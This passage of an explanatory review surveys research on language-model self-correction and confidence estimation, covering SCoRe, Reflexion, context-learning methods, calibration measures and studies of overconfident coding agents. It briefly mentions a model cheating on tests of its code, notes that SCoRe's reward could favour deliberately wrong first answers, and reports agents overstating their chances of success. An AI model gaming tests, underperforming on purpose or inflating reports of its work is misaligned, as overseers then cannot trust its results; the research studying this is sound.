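| Expert exam questions, multiple choice | 11.0% → 13.5% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 34.2% → 35.4% |
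| Codenames (score) | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

Accuracy rose most on the logic problems, where the model must find a set of true and false values that makes a long formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check, because the model can substitute them into the formula one clause at a time. Haiku fixed about 74% of its wrong answers and didn't change any right answers to wrong ones. The check gave it a definite reason to keep or change an answer.

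Haiku's and Mistral Large's scores fell slightly on the multiple-choice puzzles, and Mistral's also fell on Wordle, a word-guessing game at which it scored almost nothing to begin with. Haiku's score also fell in Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several target words. It changed its clue in about 99% of turns when it had the chance to revise, so it cannot have been selecting which clues needed changing.

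Accuracy can also rise without good judgement. On the expert exam questions, DeepSeek changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and fixed only 17% of its wrong answers, which looks more like a second round of guessing than correction. Its accuracy still rose from 13.5% to 20.0% because so few of its first answers were right.

Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate each kind of reasoning puzzle on how easily its answers can be checked and how much reasoning it requires. Puzzles with easily checked answers tended to gain more from revision (a rank correlation of 0.65), as did puzzles that required more reasoning (0.54). Recommending films, which scored low on both, improved little or got worse. How easily answers can be checked seems a good guide to where self-correction will work, though the ratings reflect two models' judgement. The study did not test whether several fresh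 attempts and a vote would have done as well, so one of Huang and colleagues' objections remains open.

### Do better models make errors that are harder to correct?

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) argues that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to correct. Li had three models each solve 500 school maths problems, then asked them to verify and correct their wrong solutions. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of the problems and fixed 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 solved 66% and fixed 26.8%, while Claude 3 Haiku solved 70% and fixed 29.1%.

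The strongest model, however, made only 30 errors and fixed five of them. At the combined rate of the two weaker models, it would have fixed about eight. A model with the same true rate as theirs would fix five or fewer about 12% of the time, so chance could easily explain the difference. Li's 95% intervals, 6% to 35% for DeepSeek and 20% to 34% for GPT-3.5, also overlap widely. Two of the three models were already old when the paper appeared in January 2026.

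The evidence about depth of understanding is weaker still. The models classified their own errors, and DeepSeek attributed 44% to misunderstanding the problem, 33% to faulty logic and 22% to calculation. Those percentages are possible with 9, 18 or 27 errors, but not with all 30. Li also writes that hints about an error's location hurt every model, but DeepSeek corrected eight errors with a hint and five without. The hints came from the models themselves and may have pointed to the wrong step, so any harm they did does not contradict the earlier finding that a correct location helps.

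In Stav and colleagues' counts, Gemini Pro was by far the most accurate of the five models on open-answer puzzles and fixed the smallest share of its errors, about 9%, as Li would predict. But on multiple-choice puzzles it fixed 25%, the second-highest share, and on the logic problems it fixed all of its few errors. The claim may hold for some tasks, but it does not hold for all.

Even where it holds, there is a simpler explanation than depth. A strong model has already solved the easier questions, so the ones it gets wrong are harder for any model. Comparing how strong and weak models revise errors on the same questions would separate the two explanations. Either way, strong models have another advantage in revision. On the open-answer puzzles, Gemini Pro changed only about 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. When most answers are already right, keeping them matters more to final accuracy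 than correcting a larger share of the wrong ones.

### Training a model to correct itself

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used it to teach self-correction with a method called SCoRe, described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model attempts a problem, receives a request to fix any error, and tries again. An answer checker scores both attempts during training, but the model doesn't have the checker afterwards.

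Fine-tuning the model on examples of good corrections had not worked well, because a fine-tuned model makes different mistakes from the ones it has practised on. In one test, the model got better during training at correcting old, stored answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. A model can also learn to leave every answer unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to the same habit, because a model can get the maximum reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating that answer, without learning to correct mistakes.

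SCoRe counters this in two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model therefore has to improve on its usual mistakes instead of avoiding them. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, with a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, then, apart from a general penalty for drifting too far from the original model,

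total reward = r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of α above 1. With α = 2, the rewards are:

| First attempt → second attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 3 |
| Right → right | 2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 |
| Right → wrong | −1 |

The formula heavily penalises changing a right answer to a wrong one, as the condition for useful revision requires. But as written, it also gives a higher reward for a wrong answer followed by a right one than for two right answers, so a model could increase its reward by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. There is little sign that this happened. First-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% on competition maths and fell by 1.3 points, or about two problems, on a coding test.

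On the maths problems, the accuracy of the original model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers, while the SCoRe model's rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. The effect of revising therefore improved by 15.6 points, nearly all of it because the SCoRe model spoiled fewer correct answers. The share of problems where revision made a correct answer wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share where it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On coding problems, however, the share that revision fixed nearly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%.

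Both stages seem to matter. Revision raised accuracy on maths by 4.4 points with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. SCoRe also addresses the objection about equal numbers of calls. With 32 solutions per problem, a vote among independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of them for corrections raised it by 10.5.

Reasoning models now do much of this correction inside the reasoning trace. Training rewards a correct final answer, so a model benefits from catching its mistakes before it answers, without being asked to try again. This leaves less for an extra round of revision to fix. Tie and colleagues found that the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model because its training drew on one, changed little on most tests, although the smaller QwQ still improved on most. In Zhang's tests, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected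 27 wrong maths answers and changed 31 right ones to wrong, but nearly half of its first traces hit a length limit, so the results don't reflect its full ability.

When a model writes "wait" in its reasoning trace, changes course and improves its answer, the trace does not show whether the model noticed a flaw or just did better on another try. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of picture-and-word puzzles, is designed to separate these explanations. Starting from the point in the trace where a conflict appears, it varies whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning and whether it searches independently for other answers.

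Smaller models can get some of the benefit from a more structured prompt. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) had 8-billion-parameter models plan, monitor and evaluate their work in separate steps, and report three times as many successful corrections. This would improve f, but the effect on accuracy also depends on s. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) has the model write an abstract description of the task to guide its corrections. A small model can use a description written by a larger one, which is an early example of passing a lesson from one system to another.

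### Reflexion

*Reflexion* is an agent method from 2023 that turns a failure into a written note for the next attempt. With the billing agent, the loop would run as follows:

1. The agent writes the refund function.
2. A test compares its refunds with the accountants' figures and returns a failure.
3. The agent reads the record of its attempt and writes a reflection, such as "I used today's exchange rate, but the books require the rate from the day of purchase."
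4. The program that runs the agent stores this reflection in memory.
5. The agent tries again with the reflection in its prompt.

The model's weights stay the same throughout. *Reflexion* (2023) calls this verbal reinforcement, since a sentence replaces the numerical update used in ordinary reinforcement learning. Memory has to be limited because everything in it takes up space in the prompt. The version in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), for example, keeps at most three reflections and discards the oldest first.

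*Reflexion* reports gains of 22 percentage points on simulated household tasks over 12 rounds of learning, 20 points on questions that require combining several facts, and up to 11 points on Python programming. The method depends heavily on the outcome signal in step 2. Huang and colleagues point out that on the factual questions the signal came from the correct answers, so the agent kept trying until it was right. That is reasonable in a game or a program with good tests, where success and failure can be checked, but less reasonable for questions whose answers nobody has yet.

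Written reflection does not replace external feedback. When Tie and colleagues ran Reflexion without external tools, average accuracy fell on five of six datasets, including from 86.5% to 67.6% on school maths. With tools, accuracy rose on all six. The researchers suggest that weaker models kept repeating wrong answers without outside feedback to correct them.

### Lessons for other tasks

A reflection written for a second attempt at one task may be useless for other tasks. "Change line 40" helps only in the refund program, while "check which date's exchange rate the accounts require" could help with any program that handles foreign payments. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) criticises Reflexion and its successors because they build a context for a single interaction and do not accumulate knowledge. Several later methods are designed to retain lessons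 across tasks.

*ReasoningBank* (2025) stores strategies instead of full records, and draws them from successes as well as failures. It also has the agent attempt the same task several times. If one billing run checks the accounting rules first and succeeds while another skips them and fails, comparing the two suggests that the check made the difference. *ReasoningBank* reports consistent gains and less repeated exploration. The method depends on correctly identifying which attempts succeeded, because otherwise it may store a bad strategy as a good one.

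*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a system that attempts tasks (generation), draws lessons from the results (reflection), and decides what to add to the instructions that later attempts will read (curation). The system maintains this context over time, much as a team maintains a manual. Reflection needs evidence of how the attempts turned out.

A later method also revises the procedure for writing the manual. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) argues that earlier methods are biased towards contexts that are too short or too long. Its method lets the length vary from about 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. The paper reports higher training accuracy than Agentic Context Engineering with 4.8 times fewer attempts. But training accuracy is measured on the tasks that supplied the lessons, so it is weak evidence of how well the lessons carry over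 to new tasks.

*GEPA* (2025) comes closest to treating a lesson as a hypothesis. It samples records of an agent's work, diagnoses problems in them, proposes changes to the prompt and tests them. It also keeps several prompts that no other prompt beats on every task, so that it can combine their strengths. One prompt might handle currencies well and another sales tax, and a search that kept only the prompt with the best average might lose one of these lessons. *GEPA* reports a higher final score than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with far fewer attempts. It also beat MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimiser at the time, by 12 points on a 2025 mathematics competition, which is between three and four of the competition's 30 problems.

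*GEPA* can test a change only if the results can be scored. In the billing case, they might be scored against old refunds with known correct amounts. Without such a reference, the system has to judge for itself whether the work succeeded, and that judgement is often what failed originally.

### How lessons go wrong

The agent may store a false diagnosis. Suppose the exchange-rate error caused the wrong refund on a day when the payment provider was slow, and the agent records the plausible lesson "retry when the provider responds slowly". The error will return, and the next agent may look for it in the wrong place. Agents also notice few of their errors, so most errors never produce a lesson, and an agent can store a run with an unnoticed error as a success.

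A model that knows the right answer may still write a poor lesson from its mistake. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed small models their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer, and asked them to write a hint that would lead to that answer without giving it away. The models then tried again with their hints. Average accuracy rose by only 4.4 points, and part of that may have come from having another attempt. Many hints were too general, contradicted themselves or had little content, and longer hints tended to go with smaller gains. The largest of these models had 8 billion parameters, so stronger ones may well write better hints, but an agent at work seldom has the correct answer to learn from, as these models did.

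A true lesson can also be too broad. "Always use the exchange rate from the day of purchase" is right for refunds in the billing program. If the agent applies it to a subscription renewal, which the company charges at the current rate, the agent introduces a new error. The lesson needs to state when it applies, as HACKER's comments did for the operations in its blocks world. Several examples would help establish those conditions, but a note written after one failure is based on only one example.

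Even a correct, well-phrased lesson can make a model's work worse. Reitich asked a model to revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them without extra material, and 100 when the prompt included material that another model had written to help. This material was not a stored lesson, and the experiment left out failing programs, which the material might have helped to fix. Still, the result shows that additional text can make a model damage work it would otherwise have left intact, and an agent with a larger memory has more such text to read.

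Like a revision, a lesson is useful only if it prevents more failures than it causes. If a lesson prevents 30% of an agent's failures but turns 5% of its successes into failures, an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks would gain 3 percentage points and lose 4.5. An agent that succeeds on half its tasks would gain 15 points and lose 2.5. Notes that helped an older model can therefore hurt a stronger successor. Retrieving a lesson only for the tasks it concerns would reduce the losses, and running the agent on the same tasks with and without the lesson would show whether it is worth keeping.

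### Would better self-correction make AI safer?

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who has also studied the neuroscience of decision-making, argues that better metacognition would probably help with alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. He thinks language models lack many of the habits people use to catch their own errors. A model with mostly good tendencies may still sometimes act against them. With better metacognition, it might notice that cheating on a test of its code conflicts with most of its instructions, and stop. It might also question a new goal before writing it into long-term memory, where the goal could influence everything the model does later.

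Herd's other reason is that developers plan to use AI systems to help solve alignment, and he worries that these systems will produce convincing but mistaken work and agree too readily with the people they assist. If they get better at complex arguments without getting better at finding their own mistakes, people will have more trouble spotting those mistakes.

The main objection is that the same skills make AI systems more capable, and so bring dangerous systems closer. They would also make a system with bad goals more effective at pursuing them. Herd accepts both points, but answers that developers are already working on these skills because reliable systems sell. He also argues that faster progress on metacognition than on other abilities would probably be a net benefit, though he admits he can't be sure.

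The results on self-correction support the objection more directly than they support the hope. SCoRe made a model better at competition maths and coding, which is a gain in capability, and its reward depended on an answer checker. Revision without feedback has also worked best where a model can check its answer against explicit constraints. A model can check whether a set of values satisfies a formula much more easily than whether an action fits the intentions behind its training. Herd's argument depends on self-correction working for judgements about those intentions, where there is the least evidence that it works.

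## Estimating the chance of being right

A system that revises only its doubtful answers must first identify them. It also helps if an agent can estimate its chance of success, both before it starts a long job and before it hands over the result. If the billing agent had estimated its chance of handling refunds correctly at 40%, the company would probably have checked the work.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did much to establish this line of research with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested whether a model can predict which questions it will answer correctly, and called the predicted probability that it knows the answer P(IK), for "I know". The models' predictions often distinguished the questions they answered correctly from those they did not. Predicting success on an agent's task is a different problem, because the result depends on a long series of actions as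 well as on what the model knows.

### Sources of an estimate

The probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens are the cheapest source, since the model computes them anyway. Multiplying them together would penalise long answers, so researchers often average their logarithms over the L tokens of the answer:

average log-probability = (1/L) × [log p(x₁ | question) + … + log p(x_L | question, x₁, …, x_{L−1})]

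The average still depends on the wording as well as the claim, and it is less informative after a reasoning trace. Once the trace contains "so the answer is 95", the model will repeat 95 with near certainty, even if the reasoning was doubtful.

Another source is agreement between samples. If a model answers the same question ten times and keeps changing its answer, it is probably guessing. Different wordings of one answer should not count as disagreement, so Kuhn and colleagues (2023) proposed semantic entropy, which groups the samples by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. If pⱼ is the share of samples in group j, then

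semantic entropy = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Suppose we ask the billing agent ten times which exchange rate a refund should use. If eight answers mean the rate on the day of purchase and two mean the current rate, the entropy is 0.72 bits. An even split gives 1 bit, and ten answers with the same meaning give 0. The method needs several runs. It also misses consistent errors, because an agent that wrongly assumes the current rate every time has an entropy of 0.

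The simplest method is to ask the model for a number expressing how likely its answer is to be right. This works with any model, including those whose token probabilities are not public, but the numbers are coarse. According to *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), Dai (2026) found that more than 78% of the numbers given on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round values.

Researchers with access to a model's activations can also train a probe on them to predict whether an answer is right. The model doesn't have to put anything into words, but the probe needs labelled examples, and what it learns from one set of questions may not hold for another.

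### Calibration and discrimination

Probability estimates can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so a calibrated agent succeeds on 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. An agent can do well on either measure without doing well on the other. For example, an agent that succeeds 35% of the time and always states 35% is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help distinguish its successes from its failures.

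Three measures are common. Let qᵢ be the confidence in answer i, let aᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let N be the number of answers.

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. Larger bins count for more: ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|. Zero is perfect.
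- **The Brier score** is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome: (1/N) × Σᵢ (qᵢ − aᵢ)². Lower is better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination raise it.
- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

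Here is how three imaginary agents would score, if each succeeded on 35 of 100 tasks:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% on every task | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 90% on its successes, 80% on its failures | 0.56 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 60% on 50 easy tasks (30 succeed), 10% on 50 hard ones (5 succeed) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

The second agent is badly overconfident, but anyone with a record of its past results could correct its estimates by reading 90% as success and 80% as failure. The first agent's estimates can't be improved this way, because it gives the same number every time. Poor calibration is therefore the easier fault to fix. Always stating the true success rate p, as the first agent does, gives a Brier score of p(1 − p), and estimates that score higher are worse than a constant.

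Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared several sources of confidence on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They had trained it by ordinary reinforcement learning on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and had removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. They then tested it on more of these questions and on six other datasets:

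| Source of confidence | AUROC, same kind of question | ECE, same kind | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Probe on activations | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second model trained to judge answers | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The model got 63% of the first kind of question right, so its stated numbers did no better than claiming 100% on every answer. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers best, but they were nearly as overconfident as the stated numbers. The probe was well calibrated on familiar questions but lost most of that calibration on new ones. It read only the model's final layer, so a better probe might exist.

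### How much of a model's knowledge reaches its confidence

AUROC partly reflects how well a model does the task, so it is hard to use it to compare the self-knowledge of models that differ in ability. Psychologists had the same problem when studying people and developed a ratio to deal with it.

In a typical experiment, a person decides whether a faint tone was present. The person's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the internal evidence on trials with a tone and on trials without one, in standard deviations. It can be worked out from how often the person correctly reports a tone (hits) and how often they report one that was not there (false alarms):

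d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The person also rates their confidence in each decision. Meta-d′ is the sensitivity an ideal observer would need to produce those ratings if they used all the available evidence to judge their confidence. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.75, and the person did not use all the evidence behind their decisions when rating their confidence. The ratio can exceed 1 when the person rates their confidence using information they did not use to make the decision.

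Dai found ratios of 0.62 to 0.92 for language models' stated confidence. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on factual questions, in 224,000 trials. Mistral had the highest d′ (1.60) but the lowest ratio (0.85, 95% interval 0.77 to 0.94), and it was the only model whose interval excluded 1. Gemma 2 had the lowest d′ (0.95) and a ratio of 1.05.

However, this study calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from the same average log-probability of the answer, so it did not compare what a model knows with a separate judgement about that knowledge. The calculation also assumes that the evidence for right and wrong answers is equally spread out. Mistral departed furthest from this assumption, so its low ratio may partly be a statistical artefact. Dai's ratios are closer to the original question because they use the confidence that models report.

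In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used a simpler measure. They asked a model trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew each answer. A hit is a "yes" for a question the model answers correctly, and a false alarm is a "yes" for one it gets wrong. The rates of hits and false alarms give a d′ of 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash. By the published rates, Claude claimed to know the answers to about 84% of the questions it got right and 53% of those it got wrong. For Gemini, the figures were 97% and 88%. Gemini's claims still matched its results most often, in 91% of cases, because it nearly always said yes and was nearly always right.

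More accurate models are not necessarily better at judging their own answers. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 items in six sets. On five of the sets, the models chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. The score was the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, with 39 percentage points, but was ninth in accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was sixth in accuracy but scored −1. DeepSeek R1 withdrew over 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right. On the set designed to test confidence, larger models did better in the GPT-5.4 family and worse in the Qwen family.

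The ranking is uncertain because accurate models make few errors to measure. Sonnet scored 93 points on one set of 88 items, but it got only two of them wrong (97.7% accuracy). Without that set, its average would be about 26 points. Each model was also tested only once.

### Coding agents that expect to succeed

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) tested estimates of success on long agent tasks. It used 100 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. These changes average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

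A separate instance of the same model estimated the chance of success at several points. Before the work, it could read the task and the existing code but could not run or change anything. During the work, it read the record of the attempt so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change but could not run the tests. Its instructions for this review were either just to judge the change or to look for bugs first.

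The table shows how far the average estimate exceeded the true success rate, in percentage points, followed by the AUROC:

| Model | Before the work | After, plain review | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | +35, 0.62 | +39, 0.58 | +26, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +77, 0.53 | +55, 0.51 | +40, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +37, 0.64 | +34, 0.55 | +20, 0.64 |

In the plain review, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its work a 73% chance of being right on average, about twice its true success rate. Gemini's average estimate before starting was 99%. The best (lowest) Brier scores from any method were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Always stating each model's true success rate would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, so a company would have had better estimates from a record of past results than from any of these agents.

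All three models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than in the plain review, although the models had less information before the work. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of an internal setting without an outside reference. The reviewer saw a plausible change and estimated 82%, but the change failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished solution draws attention to how reasonable it looks and away from how hard the task was.

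This explanation is tentative because it is based on only 100 tasks. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards, and Claude's intervals are just as wide. None of the differences between the two is statistically significant, and most of the AUROCs are consistent with guessing. The overconfidence, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

The models' confidence fell as they worked, but the drop mostly did not distinguish attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% halfway and 17% at three quarters, which is below its true success rate. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. Estimates for the two groups of attempts stayed within 5 points of each other, and Claude's fell slightly more on the successes, so stopping whenever confidence dropped would have ended good attempts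 as readily as bad ones. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as its confidence fell.

Asking the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all of them. GPT's estimates dropped by 11 points on correct work and 12 on faulty work, so the request made it more pessimistic without helping it tell the two apart. It lowered GPT's expected calibration error only to 0.30, while Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success, lowered it to 0.01. Claude's estimates dropped by 8 points on correct work and 16 on faulty work, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. The search seems to have helped these two distinguish faulty work from correct work, although neither difference is significant by itself.

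In one case, a plain reviewer estimated an 85% chance that a one-line change adding a field to a search was correct. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the code further, saw that a later step would drop the field, and put the chance at 25%. The change failed. Reviews that look for bugs cost $0.52 each, compared with $0.23 for plain reviews.

Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. A bias towards their own work does not explain the models' overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's changes higher than Gemini's.

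### Learning from failure and from progress

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the same overconfidence two months earlier in a wider range of models. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer and larger Claude models were better at this, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

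A second experiment tested whether models correct their estimates after failing. Each model was offered nine work contracts in a row, each for one programming task. If it accepted a contract, it gained $1 for succeeding or lost $1 for failing. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them, and kept the earlier results in the conversation where the model could see them. Even at the ninth contract, every model expected to succeed more than half the time.

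Some models still learned to act more cautiously. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of its offers and its profits rose, whereas GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Sonnet did not get better at telling which tasks it could do, so its gains came from being more cautious overall. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so most of the bad decisions resulted from bad estimates.

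In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software problems and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, then slowly gained it on the others too. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at the end than after the first step at telling which tasks they would solve. Models that used reasoning traces did no better than the others.

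Sonnet's confidence rose as it worked in Barkan and colleagues' study, but Opus 4.5's fell in Kaddour and colleagues' study. The studies used different models and tasks, but the difference in what they asked may also matter. Barkan and colleagues asked an agent about its own work in progress, while Kaddour and colleagues had a second instance read the record and consider, among other things, whether it showed signs of confusion. If changing the request can reverse the trend, neither result is good evidence of a stable internal sense of progress.

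People are not especially good at judging their chance of being right. On trivia and hand-drawn pictures, Cash and colleagues (2025) found that language models told their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people or better. But the models had more trouble than people adjusting their confidence after seeing how they had done, according to Liu and colleagues' survey of metacognition.

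There are few results yet for the newest models. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks. On the easier of two benchmarks, the large model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, and the much smaller Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B by 22 and 38. On the harder benchmark, the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points because the models' predictions fell by less than their success rates. Comparable figures for the leading models of autumn 2026 do not seem to be public. Claude Opus 5.5's final reports were about twice as likely to be clean on work that passed as on work that failed, which suggests some ability to tell the two apart, but these reports are not probability estimates.

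### Why training produces overconfidence

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training first makes some false statements unavoidable and then rewards models for guessing. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

The first part of the argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Even if that text contains no errors, many facts in it, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a date it has not learned. A model could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then imitate the text poorly, because the text states many dates.

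Kalai and colleagues make this precise by turning the model into a classifier. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and its test is an equal mixture of valid statements and errors. They prove that

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text. For a birthday, |V|/|E| is small because each right date has 364 wrong ones, and δ should be small after pretraining because it is itself a measure of calibration. A model that cannot recognise a true birthday must therefore produce false ones. In a special case, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

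Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this by giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 20% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, guessing earns about 20 points and produces about 80 false statements, while answering "I don't know" every time earns nothing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench among the prominent benchmarks that grade this way. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how such benchmarks are scored, because a few extra tests of honesty would not outweigh them.

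*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Comparing the answers would have shown that it was guessing.

The argument explains guessing better than it explains inflated confidence. A model could guess and honestly report 20% confidence, and right-or-wrong grading would neither penalise nor reward the report, so something else must inflate the number. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* attributes the inflation to training on human ratings, which can favour a confident tone whether or not the answer is right. The survey by Liu and colleagues adds that failures and expressions of doubt are rare in training data.

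The choice of test also contributes, because researchers like difficult benchmarks. An agent whose estimates are accurate for ordinary work would look overconfident on tasks selected because models fail them. This could explain some of the gap on SWE-bench Pro, but it hardly explains Gemini's average estimate of 99%.

### Rewarding honest confidence

If grading ignores confidence, one remedy is to grade it. Damani and colleagues had a model give both an answer and a confidence q, and trained it on the reward

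reward = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 60% earns 0.36 on average, and one that states 100% earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so its most likely answer always earns the highest average reward. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence avoids any penalty but earns 0. Not every scoring rule that rewards honest confidence has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with p = 0.2 would earn about −0.3 on average, which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

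On the questions with missing paragraphs, this reward reduced the ECE of the stated numbers from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy stayed about the same (62% against 63%). The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21. Always stating 62% would have given a Brier score of about 0.24, so most of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall, and a smaller part came from distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

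The effect also partly transferred to the six other datasets, where the ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training. AUROC stayed at 0.68, which is more encouraging because a general drop in confidence can't raise it.

### Training self-knowledge directly

Park and colleagues rewarded a model for correctly reporting whether it knows an answer. The model earned 2 points for a right answer with a "yes" in the separate conversation, 0 for a wrong answer with a "yes", and 1 for any answer with a "no". A "yes" therefore earns more points on average than a "no" when the chance of being right is above 50%, and the model gains nothing by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

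Because the answer and the self-report come from separate conversations, the researchers used an evolution strategy instead of the usual training. It makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and moves the model towards the changes that scored best. For Qwen2.5 3B, d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02. By the published rates, the model claimed to know 23% of the answers it got right and 15% of those it got wrong before training, and 71% and 31% afterwards.

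The result is slightly higher than those of the three commercial models, but it doesn't show that a small model is better at judging its own answers. The commercial models answered 85–93% of the questions correctly, so their remaining errors were probably harder to recognise.

A model might also learn only that certain kinds of question are hard. To test this, Park and colleagues taught a model invented facts, then trained it to judge its own knowledge using only ordinary trivia. The model got better at judging which of the invented facts it knew, something it could not have learned from trivia alone. They report gains on other datasets and in other languages too.

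### Matching stated and internal confidence

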